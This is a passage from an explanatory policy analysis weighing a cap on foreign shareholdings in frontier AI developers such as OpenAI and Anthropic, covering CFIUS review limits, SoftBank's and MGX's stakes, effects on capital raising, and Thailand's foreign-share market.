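Other proposals would apply regardless of who owned the developer. In 2026, eight days after OpenAI published its own framework, Anthropic published a plan for a testing regime modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* criticises OpenAI's framework for specifying how federal law would override state laws in much more detail than how to measure a model's danger. Testing of this kind addresses what a model can do, so a safe model would pass even if its developer was sharing its methods with a foreign investor.

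### The case for a cap

A cap counts all foreign holdings together, unlike reviews of individual deals. Suppose five state funds from friendly countries each buy 6% of a developer, without voting rights or access to technical information. CFIUS would probably review none of these purchases, yet the funds would together own 30% of the company, which might come to depend on them for its next funding round. In 2022, President Biden ordered CFIUS to consider investment trends across an industry, but the committee can act on them only when a deal falls within its jurisdiction. A 20% cap would prevent the funds from reaching a combined 30%.

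A fixed rule also gives officials less leverage over developers, which has mattered more since the government's feud with Anthropic in 2026. A developer that stayed below a clear limit would not need officials' goodwill if Congress exempted its investors from other reviews. But that exemption would also let in the Chinese-backed fund, so Congress would probably keep the reviews, and the fixed rule would lose much of this advantage.

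Supporters can also argue for acting early, because a limit is harder to add once shares are in circulation, as ITT complained in 1934. Anthropic and SpaceX have already sold shares to the public. OpenAI could still write a limit into its charter before it lists its shares, if its existing foreign investors agreed or Congress required it.

### The case against, and the effect on capital

The main objection to a cap is that it would restrict the wrong investors. Foreigners have little voting power at the leading developers, and a cap would still admit those who buy small stakes and negotiate for information. Domestic shareholders can also harm a developer. Roytburg, citing press reports, writes that Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to reveal software vulnerabilities and took their findings to the White House, and that this led to the June order. Amazon is American, has no votes in Anthropic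 and sells competing models. It may have had good security reasons, but Anthropic could not have predicted its actions from its nationality.

Anthropic probably has plenty of room for foreign investment under a 20% cap, but OpenAI has less. SoftBank has agreed to invest a further $30 billion in OpenAI, which buys about 3.5% at a valuation of $852 billion. Added to its earlier 11%, that could give SoftBank as much as 14.5%, leaving 5.5%, or about $47 billion, for all other foreign investors. One of them, MGX, closed an investment fund of roughly $49 billion in July 2026, according to the newsletter aroko.

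A company that had reached the 20% limit could still sell foreigners a fifth of each new issue, because the shares Americans bought would enlarge the total. To raise $50 billion, it would need $40 billion from Americans. That seems possible for a popular company in a good year, as Anthropic's public offering showed. It would be harder after a fall in the market, when a developer with large computing bills might most need foreign investors to rescue it. The developer might then borrow from foreigners or rent data centres from them instead, which a share cap would permit.

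A cap can also lower the price a company gets for its shares. On Thailand's stock exchange, foreigners' shares trade separately, and when a company has reached its foreign limit, foreigners have often paid more than Thais for a stake in the same business. The gap shows that the company could have sold shares at a higher price if the law had let it sell more of them to foreigners.
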